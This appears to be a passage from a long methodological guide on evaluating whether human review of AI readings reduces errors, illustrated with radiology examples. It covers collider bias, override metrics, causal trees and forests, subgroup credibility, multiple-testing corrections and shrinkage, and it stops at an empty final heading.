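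A hospital's incident log could work the same way. Suppose radiologists review 500 of 1,000 scans, chosen at random, and review has no effect, so the error rate is 10% either way. All 100 errors eventually enter the log. So do 180 correct readings that radiologists noted for discussion during review, and 45 correct unreviewed readings from a routine audit. In the log, the error rate is 22% for reviewed scans (50 of 230) and 53% for unreviewed ones (50 of 95). Review seems to cut the error rate by more than half, but only because both review and error make a scan more likely to enter the log.

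A segment can mislead even when it is defined by a feature known before review, because that feature can be a collider. For example, radiologists might review scans only during the day, while nurses mark a scan as urgent during the day only if the patient is severely ill, but mark every scan as urgent at night. If day and night patients are equally ill and nothing else differs, the pooled comparison of day and night is fair. Among urgent scans, however, the reviewed ones all come from severely ill patients, while the unreviewed ones include scans from less ill patients, so review looks worse than it is.

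Adjusting for more variables does not guarantee the right answer. Pearl describes a system in which an analyst adjusts for five variables in turn. The apparent effect reverses at each step, and the correct answer alternates between the coarser and the finer table. Software cannot replace causal knowledge either. Teng and Lin's algorithm for finding the subgroups behind paradoxical results relies on the user having already excluded colliders from the list of features.

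### Judging reviewers by their overrides

Radiologists can override the software only after review begins, so grouping scans by override fails Pearl's first condition. If a hospital evaluates oversight by comparing the error rate on overridden scans with the rate on accepted ones, the result mostly reflects which scans its radiologists found doubtful.

Overrides are more informative if the software's original readings are on file and experts know the truth. When the only possible readings are "bleed" and "no bleed", every override either rescues a case or spoils it. If review changes nothing else, then

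oversight effect on accuracy = (right overrides − wrong overrides) / all reviewed cases.

Override accuracy is calculated only over the readings a radiologist overrides, so it doesn't reflect how many errors they correct overall. A cautious radiologist who overrides 20 readings in 1,000 and is right on 18 has an override accuracy of 90% and adds 1.6 percentage points to overall accuracy. A bolder colleague who overrides 100 and is right on 70 has an override accuracy of 70% but adds 4 points. Ranking the two by override accuracy would put the less useful one first.

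When a scan has more than two possible readings, a radiologist can replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides that are right 40% of the time still help if the software would have been right on only 10% of those scans.

*UserHarness* (2026) distinguishes the two measures in a test where an AI model, not a person, audits another program's answers. The first is the share of overrides that give the correct answer. The second, which corresponds to the oversight effect, is the difference in accuracy between two otherwise identical runs, only one of which allows the auditor to override answers.

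Outside such tests, which cases a person overrides depends partly on how the oversight is arranged. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed from Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% when the judge had, so seeing the advice changed which disagreements remained. The selective labels problem also makes it impossible to know who was right in many disagreements. The researchers therefore compared cases by whether the judge was randomly assigned to see the advice, not by whether the judge followed it.

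Override rates can still serve as a warning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not really reviewing. This argument is persuasive over thousands of cases, but at an error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 scans has a 60% chance of containing no errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate does not prove good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planting the faults before review prevents the reviewers' choices from affecting which cases count, but the catch rate leaves out correct readings that reviewers wrongly change.

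### Choosing the weights

Even after an analyst has chosen valid segments, the overall result depends on how much weight each one gets. For a decision about a particular hospital, each segment should be weighted by its share of that hospital's cases. A test set may deliberately include many unusual scans so that researchers have enough to study. With the error rates in the earlier cancellation example, review would remove 1.5 errors per 100 scans if half of the test scans were unusual. At a hospital where 10% of scans are unusual, the same error rates mean that review would add 0.5 errors per 100 scans.

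Reweighting assumes that error rates within each segment will be the same in the hospital as in the test, which may not be true. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which *Counting the Bandages* calls the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists may therefore do worse on unusual scans when they see few of them.

The cost of errors can change the verdict too. In the cancellation example, the error rate was 8% with or without review. Let an error on a routine scan cost 1 unit and an error on an unusual scan cost 10. The expected loss per 100 scans is then

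AI alone: 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 44

with review: 4.8 × 1 + 3.2 × 10 = 36.8.

Review saves 7.2 units, before counting the radiologists' time. It results in as many errors as using the AI alone, but fewer of them are on the scans where errors are expensive.

Whether review reduces the expected loss depends on both the case mix and how harmful each type of error is. If u is the share of unusual scans and an error on one is k times as harmful as an error on a routine scan, review changes the expected loss per 100 scans by (1 − u) − 4uk. When 10% of scans are unusual, review adds errors overall but still reduces the expected loss if k is above 2.25.

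A serious objection to all this is that somebody who has already seen the results can choose weights to support either verdict without altering any data, because review does harm in one segment and good in the other. A manager who wants to save on radiologists can call errors on unusual scans no worse than others and stress how rare such scans are. A radiology department can support the opposite verdict by setting k at 10. This is impossible only if review helps in every segment or harms in every segment.

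One protection is to fix the weights before anyone sees the results, preferably with help from people who have no stake in the verdict. Another is to report how the verdict depends on the weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for the relative weight of false alarms and missed problems. They find the ranges of values for which the data support giving the judge advice, support withholding it, or leave the answer unclear. A hospital could publish its break-even value of k with the error rates for each segment, so that readers who weigh the errors differently can do their own calculation.

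Large weights also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. If the hospital had tested 1,000 scans under each arrangement, only 200 in each set would be unusual, and the weight of 10 would multiply the uncertainty about those scans. The estimated saving of 7.2 units would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 units either way, so the hospital could not rule out that review increases the loss.

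## How do causal trees and forests find segments?

An analyst who already suspects that review works differently on routine and unusual scans can test this with a regression. Let W be 1 if a radiologist reviewed the scan and 0 if not, and let U be 1 if the scan is unusual and 0 if it is routine. The model is

error rate = b₀ + b₁W + b₂U + b₃(W × U).

The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of review depend on the type of scan. With the error rates from the cancellation example, b₀ is 5, b₁ is +1, b₂ is 15 and b₃ is −5, all in percentage points. Review therefore raises the error rate by 1 point on routine scans (b₁) and lowers it by 4 points on unusual ones (b₁ + b₃). If radiologists reviewed scans chosen at random, a regression without the interaction would estimate an effect of about zero.

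This works only because the analyst knew to include U. A hospital's records might contain 40 yes-or-no features of each scan, which gives 40 possible interactions with review, plus 780 for pairs of features and 9,880 for groups of three. Features such as age also need a cut-off. Including all these terms in one model would make most of the estimates very imprecise, and testing them one at a time would produce false positives.

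Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, describe the fear that researchers will keep searching for subgroups and report only those with extreme effects. Researchers running clinical trials guard against this by naming their subgroups in advance, but that makes it hard to discover strong, unexpected effects. Causal trees and forests search for such effects automatically, with safeguards against mistaking chance variation for a real effect.

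### How a causal tree chooses its splits

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort cases into final groups, called leaves. An ordinary regression tree picks the questions that best predict the outcome, so it would probably separate easy scans from hard ones even if review helped equally on both. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) changed the method to find groups that differ in the effect of a treatment, and called the result a causal tree.

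The algorithm starts with all the scans in one group and tries every available way of dividing them in two. For each split, it estimates the effect of review on each side as the error rate with review minus the error rate without it. It then scores the splits, keeps the best one and repeats the process inside each new group.

The main part of the score is the average squared effect, weighted by each side's share of the scans. Splitting routine from unusual scans gives

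0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4.0.

Without a split, the effect is zero and so is its square. A split on an irrelevant feature, such as the last digit of the patient's record number, also gives a value near zero, because the effect is close to zero on both sides. Squaring prevents the +1 and the −4 from cancelling.

The gain from any split is the product of the two sides' shares and the squared difference between their effects, here 0.8 × 0.2 × 5² = 4.0. A split therefore scores well if the effects are far apart and neither side is tiny.

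The score also needs a penalty, because squaring turns random error in either direction into an apparent gain. Suppose that a coin flip decided which of 20,000 scans radiologists reviewed, and that the algorithm uses 10,000 of them to choose its splits. Over many repetitions of this trial, the average scores would be:

| Split | Squared effects, as estimated | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
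| Record number ends in 0 or 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Routine or unusual | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Without the penalty, splitting on the record number would look better than not splitting. Athey and Imbens calculate the penalty from the variation in outcomes within each leaf, so it is larger for small or noisy leaves.

For features such as age, the algorithm has to try many cut-offs. Moving the cut-off past a single patient changes the error rate of either the reviewed or the unreviewed scans, but not both, so the estimated effect can fluctuate. Athey and Imbens therefore move small batches of treated and untreated cases across the cut-off together. In their simulations, they also require at least 25 of each in every leaf.

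The algorithm may split cases into two groups even if review has the same effect on both. For example, separating easy scans from hard ones makes the outcomes in each leaf more alike, which reduces the penalty. To find out whether the effects differ, the analyst still has to compare the estimated effects in the leaves.

### Pruning and honest estimation

When an algorithm tries many features, some will look useful by luck. If the 10,000 scans had 100 irrelevant features, like the record number, and no relevant ones, the largest gap between the effects on a feature's two sides would typically be about 3.7 points, which is more than enough to overcome the penalty.

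One safeguard is pruning, in which the algorithm grows a large tree, scores it and smaller versions of it on held-out data, and removes branches that do not improve the score. In ordinary prediction, the score comes from comparing each prediction with the real outcome. Nobody observes the effect of review on a single scan, so Athey and Imbens had to show that they could estimate their score from held-out data without knowing that effect.

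Their other safeguard is honest estimation, which uses one half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. The scans that made an irrelevant feature look important therefore do not influence the reported effects. In a fresh half of the data, the 3.7-point gap would on average be zero.

Athey and Imbens tested this in simulations where they knew the true effects. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the same data chose the splits and estimated the effects, the causal tree's intervals contained it only 80–85% of the time, compared with 89–90% under honest estimation. Honest estimation was less precise, however. With the same total amount of data, trees that used all of it for both steps had a mean squared error 7–24% lower.

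A causal tree gives the hospital a short list of segments, each with an estimated effect and a confidence interval. Staff can remember a rule such as "unusual scans in patients over 70", which helps if they have to apply it themselves.

### From one tree to a forest

An algorithm that chooses the best split one step at a time can miss segments that depend on two features together. Suppose review helps on children's scans from an old machine and adults' scans from a new one, but does equal harm on the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the average effect is zero for each age group and each machine, so splitting on either feature alone shows no difference.

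*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) traces limits on how accurate causal trees can be to this step-by-step search. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that a shallow tree, even an honest one, can remain inaccurate for some kinds of cases no matter how much data is used.

Wager and Athey's causal forest estimates the effect for a given kind of scan by averaging the estimates of many trees. Each tree uses half of a random subsample of the data to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects. The division is redrawn for every tree, so a scan used to choose splits in one tree can be used to estimate effects in another. The choice of features to split on is also partly random, so the trees differ.

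The forest also provides a confidence interval for each estimate, based on how strongly the trees' estimates depend on which scans they included. Wager and Athey proved that in large samples the estimates centre on the true effect and follow a normal distribution, if outcomes change smoothly with the features and some other conditions hold.

Outside an experiment, a forest must also adjust for routing. The version in common use is the generalised random forest, which Athey, Tibshirani and Wager published in 2019. As Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, explain, the software first predicts two quantities from each case's features. For a scan, these are m, its chance of an error, and e, its chance of review. It then estimates the effect as

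Σ α(Y − m)(W − e) / Σ α(W − e)².

Y is 1 if the final reading was wrong and 0 if it was right. The weight α measures how often a scan falls in the same leaf as the kind of scan we are asking about.

The routing example, in which radiologists mostly reviewed hard scans, shows how this works. Radiologists reviewed 20% of the easy scans and 80% of the hard ones, and the error rates were 3.6% for all easy scans and 32% for all hard ones. Subtracting these predictions gives:

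| Scans | Number | W − e | Average Y − m, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, reviewed | 100 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| Easy, not reviewed | 400 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Hard, reviewed | 400 | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Hard, not reviewed | 100 | −0.8 | +8.0 |

If every scan has equal weight, the top of the formula is −960 and the bottom is 160, so the estimated effect is −6 points. In the pooled figures, review appeared to add 13.2 points. The estimate is −2 if only easy scans have weight and −10 if only hard scans do.

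Wager and Athey's original forest lacks this step, and its splits can mislead. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives an example with six cases in which treatment has no effect. Cases that would have higher outcomes with or without treatment are more likely to receive it, so treatment appears to raise outcomes. Splitting on the feature responsible would remove this bias, but the estimated effect would then be zero on both sides, so the original rule scores that split zero. It selects an irrelevant feature instead, which leaves an estimated effect of 0.5 on one side and 0 on the other. Ihlo and Behr propose a rule that scores the removal of bias separately from differences in effect and labels each split accordingly.

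### When honesty costs accuracy

Honest estimation is the default in widely used software, but Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) argue in *Honesty in Causal Forests* that it shouldn't be. In their simplest example, treatment helps people who have one feature and harms everyone else by the same amount, and the average effect is zero. An honest tree can use only half of its data to search for that feature, so it misses the feature more often.

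In a comparison on 7,004 datasets, forests that used all their data both to choose splits and to estimate effects were more accurate than honest forests about three-quarters of the time. The datasets combined real records from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. The gap in accuracy tended to be larger in the datasets where the honest forests did better. Where differences in effect were easiest to detect, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate as the others. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, they needed about 7% less.

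These results concern the accuracy of individual estimates, not the reliability of confidence intervals. A hospital that wants to claim that review does harm on routine scans should use honest estimation, because the claim depends on a confidence interval that excludes zero. If it only wants to rank scans by how much review would help, it may do better without honest estimation. Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest using a separate forest for each purpose.

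### Checking a forest's output

A forest gives different estimates for different cases even if the true effect is the same for all of them. Athey and Wager analysed simulated data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, modelled on a national study of whether encouraging a "growth mindset" improves students' achievement. The forest's estimates varied visibly from student to student, but neither of two tests found significant evidence that the true effects differed.

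A calibration test compares predicted differences in effect with observed ones. Suppose a forest predicts that review changes the error rate by +2 points on routine scans and −8 on unusual ones, but new data show +1 and −4. The slope relating observed to predicted effects is then 0.5, because the predicted effects are 10 points apart and the observed ones only 5. As *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) explains, the slope should be close to one if the estimates are well calibrated and close to zero if the differences are spurious.

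It is safest to run the test on cases the forest has never used. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field experiment on loan repayment, randomly split its participants into training and test sets for this purpose. It easily rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same for everyone.

Athey and Wager's other test split the students at the median predicted effect and estimated the actual effect in each half. Researchers often use more groups, such as fifths. If the forest has found real differences in the effect, the groups with the largest predicted effects should also have the largest measured ones.

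Rank-weighted average treatment effects don't require the analyst to choose a number of groups. The analyst ranks cases by predicted benefit, compares the average benefit in the top 10%, the top 20% and so on with the average over all cases, and combines the differences. In the cancellation example, a perfect ranking would put the unusual scans first. Review removes 4 errors per 100 scans in the top 20%, 1.5 in the top 40% and none over all scans. With a random ranking, the difference from the overall average would be about zero at every step.

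Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues designed the measure to work with any ranking, so a hospital could use it to compare a forest with a radiologist's rule of thumb (*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, 2021). They found no significant evidence that treatment effects differed between people in two large blood-pressure trials, but robust evidence that they did in a marketing trial.

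All these checks need to account for which data come from the same reviewer or hospital. Students in one school may resemble each other in ways that nobody recorded, so Athey and Wager sampled whole schools rather than individual students when building each tree. Likewise, 10,000 scans reviewed by five radiologists provide little evidence about how a sixth would perform.

Even when a forest passes every test, it is hard to tell which features matter. Software can count how often the trees split on each feature. But Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) warn in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that these counts can favour features with many possible values over yes-or-no ones. Age might therefore rank above "previous brain surgery" even if surgery matters more. Their method breaks each estimate into contributions from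 single features and pairs of features.

### The De-paradox Tree

Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree deals with routing and opposite effects in two separate stages. The first stage looks for groups in which treated and untreated cases have similar features. It measures the imbalance with a kernel distance, which is based on a score for how similar two cases are:

distance = average similarity among treated cases + average similarity among untreated cases − 2 × average similarity between treated and untreated cases.

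In the routing example, let the similarity be 1 for two scans of the same difficulty and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.68 among reviewed scans, 0.68 among unreviewed scans and 0.32 between reviewed and unreviewed scans, so the distance is 0.72. Once the tree separates easy scans from hard ones, the distance between reviewed and unreviewed scans is zero within each group.

The second stage searches each balanced group for a split where one side does better with treatment and the other without it. In the cancellation example, it would separate routine scans, where the effect is +1, from unusual scans, where it is −4. It would not separate scans with an effect of −2 from scans with an effect of −10, because review is better for both. This is enough for a hospital that only needs to decide whether review does more good than harm, but not for one that must also decide where radiologists'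 limited time would prevent the most errors.

Teng and Lin tested the De-paradox Tree on simulated data, where it produced smaller and better-balanced trees than the other methods, although one of those methods estimated the effects more accurately. They also altered data from a real experiment on voter turnout so that two features influenced who received a letter and two others determined whether the letter helped. In the versions with medium and strong alterations, the De-paradox Tree split on all four features. A combination of two existing methods missed some of them.

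The results on unaltered data are less convincing. In a well-known dataset on job training, the estimated effect on earnings was slightly negative overall but positive in all three groups the tree found. Teng and Lin conclude that the programme seems to benefit all three groups. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the overall effect and for each group include zero, so the data are compatible with a reversal but do not establish one.

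In data from an online programming course, studying more examples had almost no overall association with quiz scores. Among students with low initial scores who worked slowly, the association was clearly positive (0.23, interval 0.07 to 0.40). However, working speed was measured while students used the examples, so it was not known before treatment and may partly result from how they used them. The tree also estimated effects from the same students it used to choose the groups, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups.

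### What fails when routing depends on something unrecorded

All these methods assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, chance alone determines which ones a person reviews. They also assume that every kind of case could be reviewed or not, and that reviewing one case does not affect another. Regression also requires the analyst to include the right terms, and the De-paradox Tree requires a list of features with no colliders. Flipping a coin to decide whether a person reviews each scan guarantees the first assumption, which observational records can never guarantee.

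A tree can find a segment that doesn't exist when the assumption about routing fails. Suppose review lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points on every kind of scan. Half of all scans look murky, but the records don't show which ones.

| Scans | Error rate with review | Error rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 4% |
| Murky | 18% | 20% |

At night, radiologists choose scans to review at random, and the error rates are 10% with review and 12% without. During the day, they glance at the images before choosing, and 80% of the scans they review are murky, compared with 20% of those they leave. The daytime error rates are 14.8% with review and 7.2% without. A causal tree would split day from night and estimate that review adds 7.6 errors per 100 scans during the day.

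Honest estimation would not catch this mistake, because radiologists chose murky scans in both halves of the data. The calibration test would probably miss it too, since new records from the same hospital would show the same pattern. Both safeguards protect against chance but not bias, and more data would only narrow the confidence interval around the biased estimate.

A strict routing rule causes a different problem. If the hospital sends every scan below 70% confidence to a radiologist, it has no unreviewed low-confidence scans to compare them with. In the forest's formula, W − e is zero for those scans, so they provide no information about the effect. If the hospital judged it safe, it could fix both problems by choosing a small share of scans at random and flipping a coin to decide whether a radiologist reviews each one.

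### Uses on human review of AI

Very few published studies, if any, use causal trees or forests to find where human review of AI helps. Researchers have applied the methods widely elsewhere. *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (2024), a review, cites studies of subjects as different as algebra videos and community forests in the Himalaya.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) used causal forests in an experiment where people wrote with AI suggestions, but it measured how close distant policy risks felt to participants, not whether they corrected the AI. Some of its features, such as the share of suggestions a participant accepted, were also determined only after participants began writing.

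The bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues is more closely related. They derive rules for which cases should come with an AI recommendation and when a decision-maker should follow it. However, their trial directly measures the assistance effect, not the oversight effect.

More often, researchers choose the segments themselves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Between two versions of the interface, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, which raises accuracy. The share of incorrect advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, which lowers accuracy, although this fall was not statistically detectable. A causal tree could instead form segments from features that people can see beforehand, such as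 the type of case or the AI's confidence.

One likely reason for the shortage is that so few experiments measure the AI alone. When an evaluator can score both readings of each archived scan, the difference between them is known to be +1, 0 or −1, so an analyst may not need a causal tree. An ordinary regression tree can predict that difference from the scan's features. The analyst should still use one half of the scans to choose the segments and the other to estimate the effects.

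## When is a subgroup finding credible?

A hospital that breaks its results down by twenty features will probably find some kind of scan on which review seems to help, even if review makes no difference anywhere. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true effect, so each test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If review made no difference, testing the 40 features and 780 pairs of features mentioned earlier would produce about 41 false positives on average.

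When a trial of human oversight finds an average effect of zero, any segment that seems to benefit by luck must be balanced by apparent harm elsewhere. Chance alone therefore produces the pattern that a defender of oversight would interpret as real benefits and harms cancelling out. Explanations are also easy to find afterwards. Radiologists having fewer interruptions could explain why review seems to work at night, but if it seemed to work during the day instead, their being less tired could explain that too.

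False subgroup findings have affected patients. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), a manual for judging such claims, describes an early trial in which aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference. In another trial, surgery on the neck arteries seemed less beneficial for patients on low-dose aspirin. The researchers had tested more than 20 features, and a later trial that randomised the dose suggested the opposite.

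### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to about 17,000 people who had had heart attacks. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers asked for results by subgroup. Richard Peto, one of the researchers, opposed this kind of searching on principle. The team agreed to do it, but first analysed the patients by star sign. The deaths appear in EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from a group of cancer trialists:

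| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

The aspirin and placebo groups were almost the same size, so their death counts can be compared directly. Aspirin cut deaths by about a fifth overall but seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. If a sixth of each group had those signs, a test of whether the effect differs between the first two rows gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would normally look like fair evidence of a difference, but there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so it is not surprising that the unluckiest pair did this badly.

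Changing the outcome can also change which segment stands out. In ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, deaths up to the day after treatment began fell by 71% among Leos, the only star sign with a significant benefit. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant, and the chance of even one false positive stays below 5%.

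The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results an analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The last position that passes sets the cut-off, and every result up to that position counts. Here are invented results for ten segments:

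| Position | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.09 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, five segments would count as findings. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four, including the third, which misses its own threshold but still counts because the fourth passes. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.005 or less and accepts only the first. A hospital that wants a list of segments to study further could reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg. If it plans to stop reviewing some kind of scan based on one result, Bonferroni is safer.

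Both corrections work only if the analyst counts every test, including abandoned ones. Few researchers apply any correction. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, which covers 2004 to 2020, found that fewer than 1% of the trials controlled the rate of false positives.

### How many cases a segment needs

Stricter thresholds make real differences harder to detect, and detection is already expensive. Power is the chance that a study gives a significant result when the effect is real. To have 80% power to distinguish an error rate of a from one of r, at the 5% level, a trial needs about this many cases with review and the same number without:

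n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + r(1 − r)] / (a − r)².

In the cancellation example, review cuts errors on unusual scans from 20% to 16% and raises them on routine scans from 5% to 6%. Detecting the fall takes about 1,450 unusual scans in each arm of the trial, and detecting the rise takes about 8,150 routine scans in each arm. Since a fifth of scans are unusual, the hospital would have to randomise about 14,500 scans to get enough unusual ones and about 20,400 to get enough routine ones.

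Small trials that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size. With 200 unusual scans in each arm, power is only 18%, and the estimated effect has to exceed about 7.5 points to be significant. The true effect is 4 points, so any significant estimate of the benefit would be about 1.9 times the true effect or more.

A study of archived scans needs far fewer scans because each one can be assessed both with and without a radiologist's oversight. If radiologists correct the AI's error on 5 of every 100 unusual scans and introduce an error on 1, about 290 unusual scans are enough to detect the 4-point gain.

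Showing that two segments differ is usually harder than showing an average effect. Suppose an analyst splits a trial into two equal halves. The estimated effect in each half has twice the variance, a measure of random error, of the overall estimate, because it uses half the data. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the overall estimate. The trial therefore needs four times as many cases to detect a difference as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect one half as large. *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), which gives guidance on effects that vary between patients, treats the fourfold figure as a best case.

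Opposite effects are easier to tell apart. In the cancellation example, the effects on routine and unusual scans differ by 5 points, which is more than either effect alone. A trial of about 10,000 scans would have 80% power to detect that difference, but only about a 50% chance of showing that review does harm on routine scans. The hospital might learn that review works better on unusual scans without learning whether to stop it on routine ones.

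### Significant here, not significant there

Many subgroup claims rest on a significant effect in one segment and a non-significant effect in another. This does not show that the effects differ. EBCTCG gives a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, split by whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates:

| Birthday | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without | Effect, in points | Significant? |
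|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even date | 18 of 500 | 22 of 500 | −0.8 | No |
| Odd date | 22 of 500 | 38 of 500 | −3.2 | Yes |
| Any date | 40 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | −2.0 | Yes |

Chance could easily explain why the treatment seems to work only for people born on odd dates. The effects for people born on odd and even dates differ by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.22.

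This direct comparison is called a test of interaction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on how to report randomised trials, recommends reporting the difference between the effects with a confidence interval, not only a p-value. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used interaction tests.

Comparing confidence intervals by eye can mislead too. If the 95% intervals for two segments do not overlap, the effects differ significantly, but they may also differ significantly when the intervals overlap, so in that case the analyst has to test the difference.

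### What makes a difference believable

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) built ICEMAN from 36 criteria that earlier writers had proposed (*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*). The version for randomised trials has five main questions.

A subgroup finding is more credible if the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference. A plan to "examine effects by age" doesn't predict a direction, and a biological or practical reason for the difference counts for much more if the researchers gave it beforehand. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, the researchers expected vasopressin to have a greater advantage in more severe cases. The results instead suggested a greater advantage in milder cases, and the failed prediction made the claim that vasopressin helps in those cases less credible.

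Another criterion is support from earlier evidence, ideally a separate trial with the same pattern. It is the hardest to meet because researchers very rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

ICEMAN also grades the p-value of the interaction test, with thresholds at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. It grades the number of features tested too, with three or fewer rated best and more than ten without a correction rated worst. Its remaining question is about cut-offs. In a breast cancer trial, researchers divided patients at the 75th percentile of a genetic score because a search had shown that this split gave the largest difference. An analyst who tries every confidence score from 50% to 99%, then reports that review works "below 70%", does the same thing. It is better to model the effect across the whole range or to choose the cut-off in advance.

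The answers lead to an overall rating in one of four bands, which correspond roughly to a probability of below 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or above 75% that the difference is real. Two answers in the worst category usually limit a claim to at most low credibility, however small its p-value. If a claim falls in the lower two bands, ICEMAN's advice is to use the overall estimate for every segment.

Even a strong subgroup finding may be only moderately credible, as a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, shows. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour of injury and by 21% when they received it between one and three hours. After three hours, it seemed to raise those deaths by 44%. The p-value for the interaction was below 0.0001, and the researchers had chosen the time bands in advance. Schandelmaier and colleagues still rate the claim as only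 moderately credible. No earlier trial had shown the pattern. The researchers had predicted that the drug would work less well with delay, but the apparent harm after three hours surprised them.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in the shorter paper that sets out the PATH recommendations, suggest combining patients' features into one score that predicts each patient's risk of a bad outcome, then comparing the treatment's effect across levels of that score. This avoids testing dozens of features separately. For oversight, the natural equivalent of the score is the predicted chance that the AI is wrong. There is good reason to expect the effect of review to vary with that chance. If the software misreads 1% of some kind of scan, review can remove at most one error per 100 scans, but it could introduce an error in any of the other 99.

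The alternative is to model how each feature changes the effect, as causal trees and forests do. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports and judged 20 of 23 claims based on risk scores credible, compared with 10 of 31 claims based on modelling the effect directly. Some of this gap arose because the review's criteria favour a single score chosen in advance. But nine of the ten credible claims from direct modelling had also held up in a separate group of patients. A hospital that finds a subgroup with a causal forest should therefore expect to need new data to convince others.

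### Shrinking extreme estimates

Even when segments really differ, chance has probably inflated the estimate for the one with the most impressive result, so that estimate will tend to move closer to the average in new data. This regression to the mean can also create a false correlation between reviewers' unaided accuracy and their gain from AI. Honest estimation prevents the search for splits from inflating the estimates, but the exaggeration returns if an analyst then picks out the leaf with the best result.

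Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average effect:

shrunk estimate = average + B × (segment estimate − average), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the segment's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across segments. A noisy estimate has a large s, so B is small and the estimate moves a long way.

An analyst can estimate τ from how much the segment estimates vary. Suppose a hospital has ten segments, each with a standard error of 4 points, and an average effect of zero. Chance alone would give the estimates a variance of about 16. If their variance is 25, the excess of 9 is the estimate of τ², so B is 9/25, or 0.36. A segment where review seemed to remove 10 errors per 100 scans then gets a shrunk estimate of 3.6. With a standard error of 1 point and the same τ, B would be 0.9 and the shrunk estimate would be 9.

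Shrinkage assumes that nobody had a reason, before seeing the data, to expect one segment to differ from the rest. If radiologists already know that the software fails on patients with metal implants, pulling that segment towards the average discards useful knowledge. With only two or three segments, the estimate of τ is also very unreliable. Shrinkage doesn't correct bias either, so a segment that looks bad because radiologists chose its worst scans for review will still look bad.

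### The case against trusting the average

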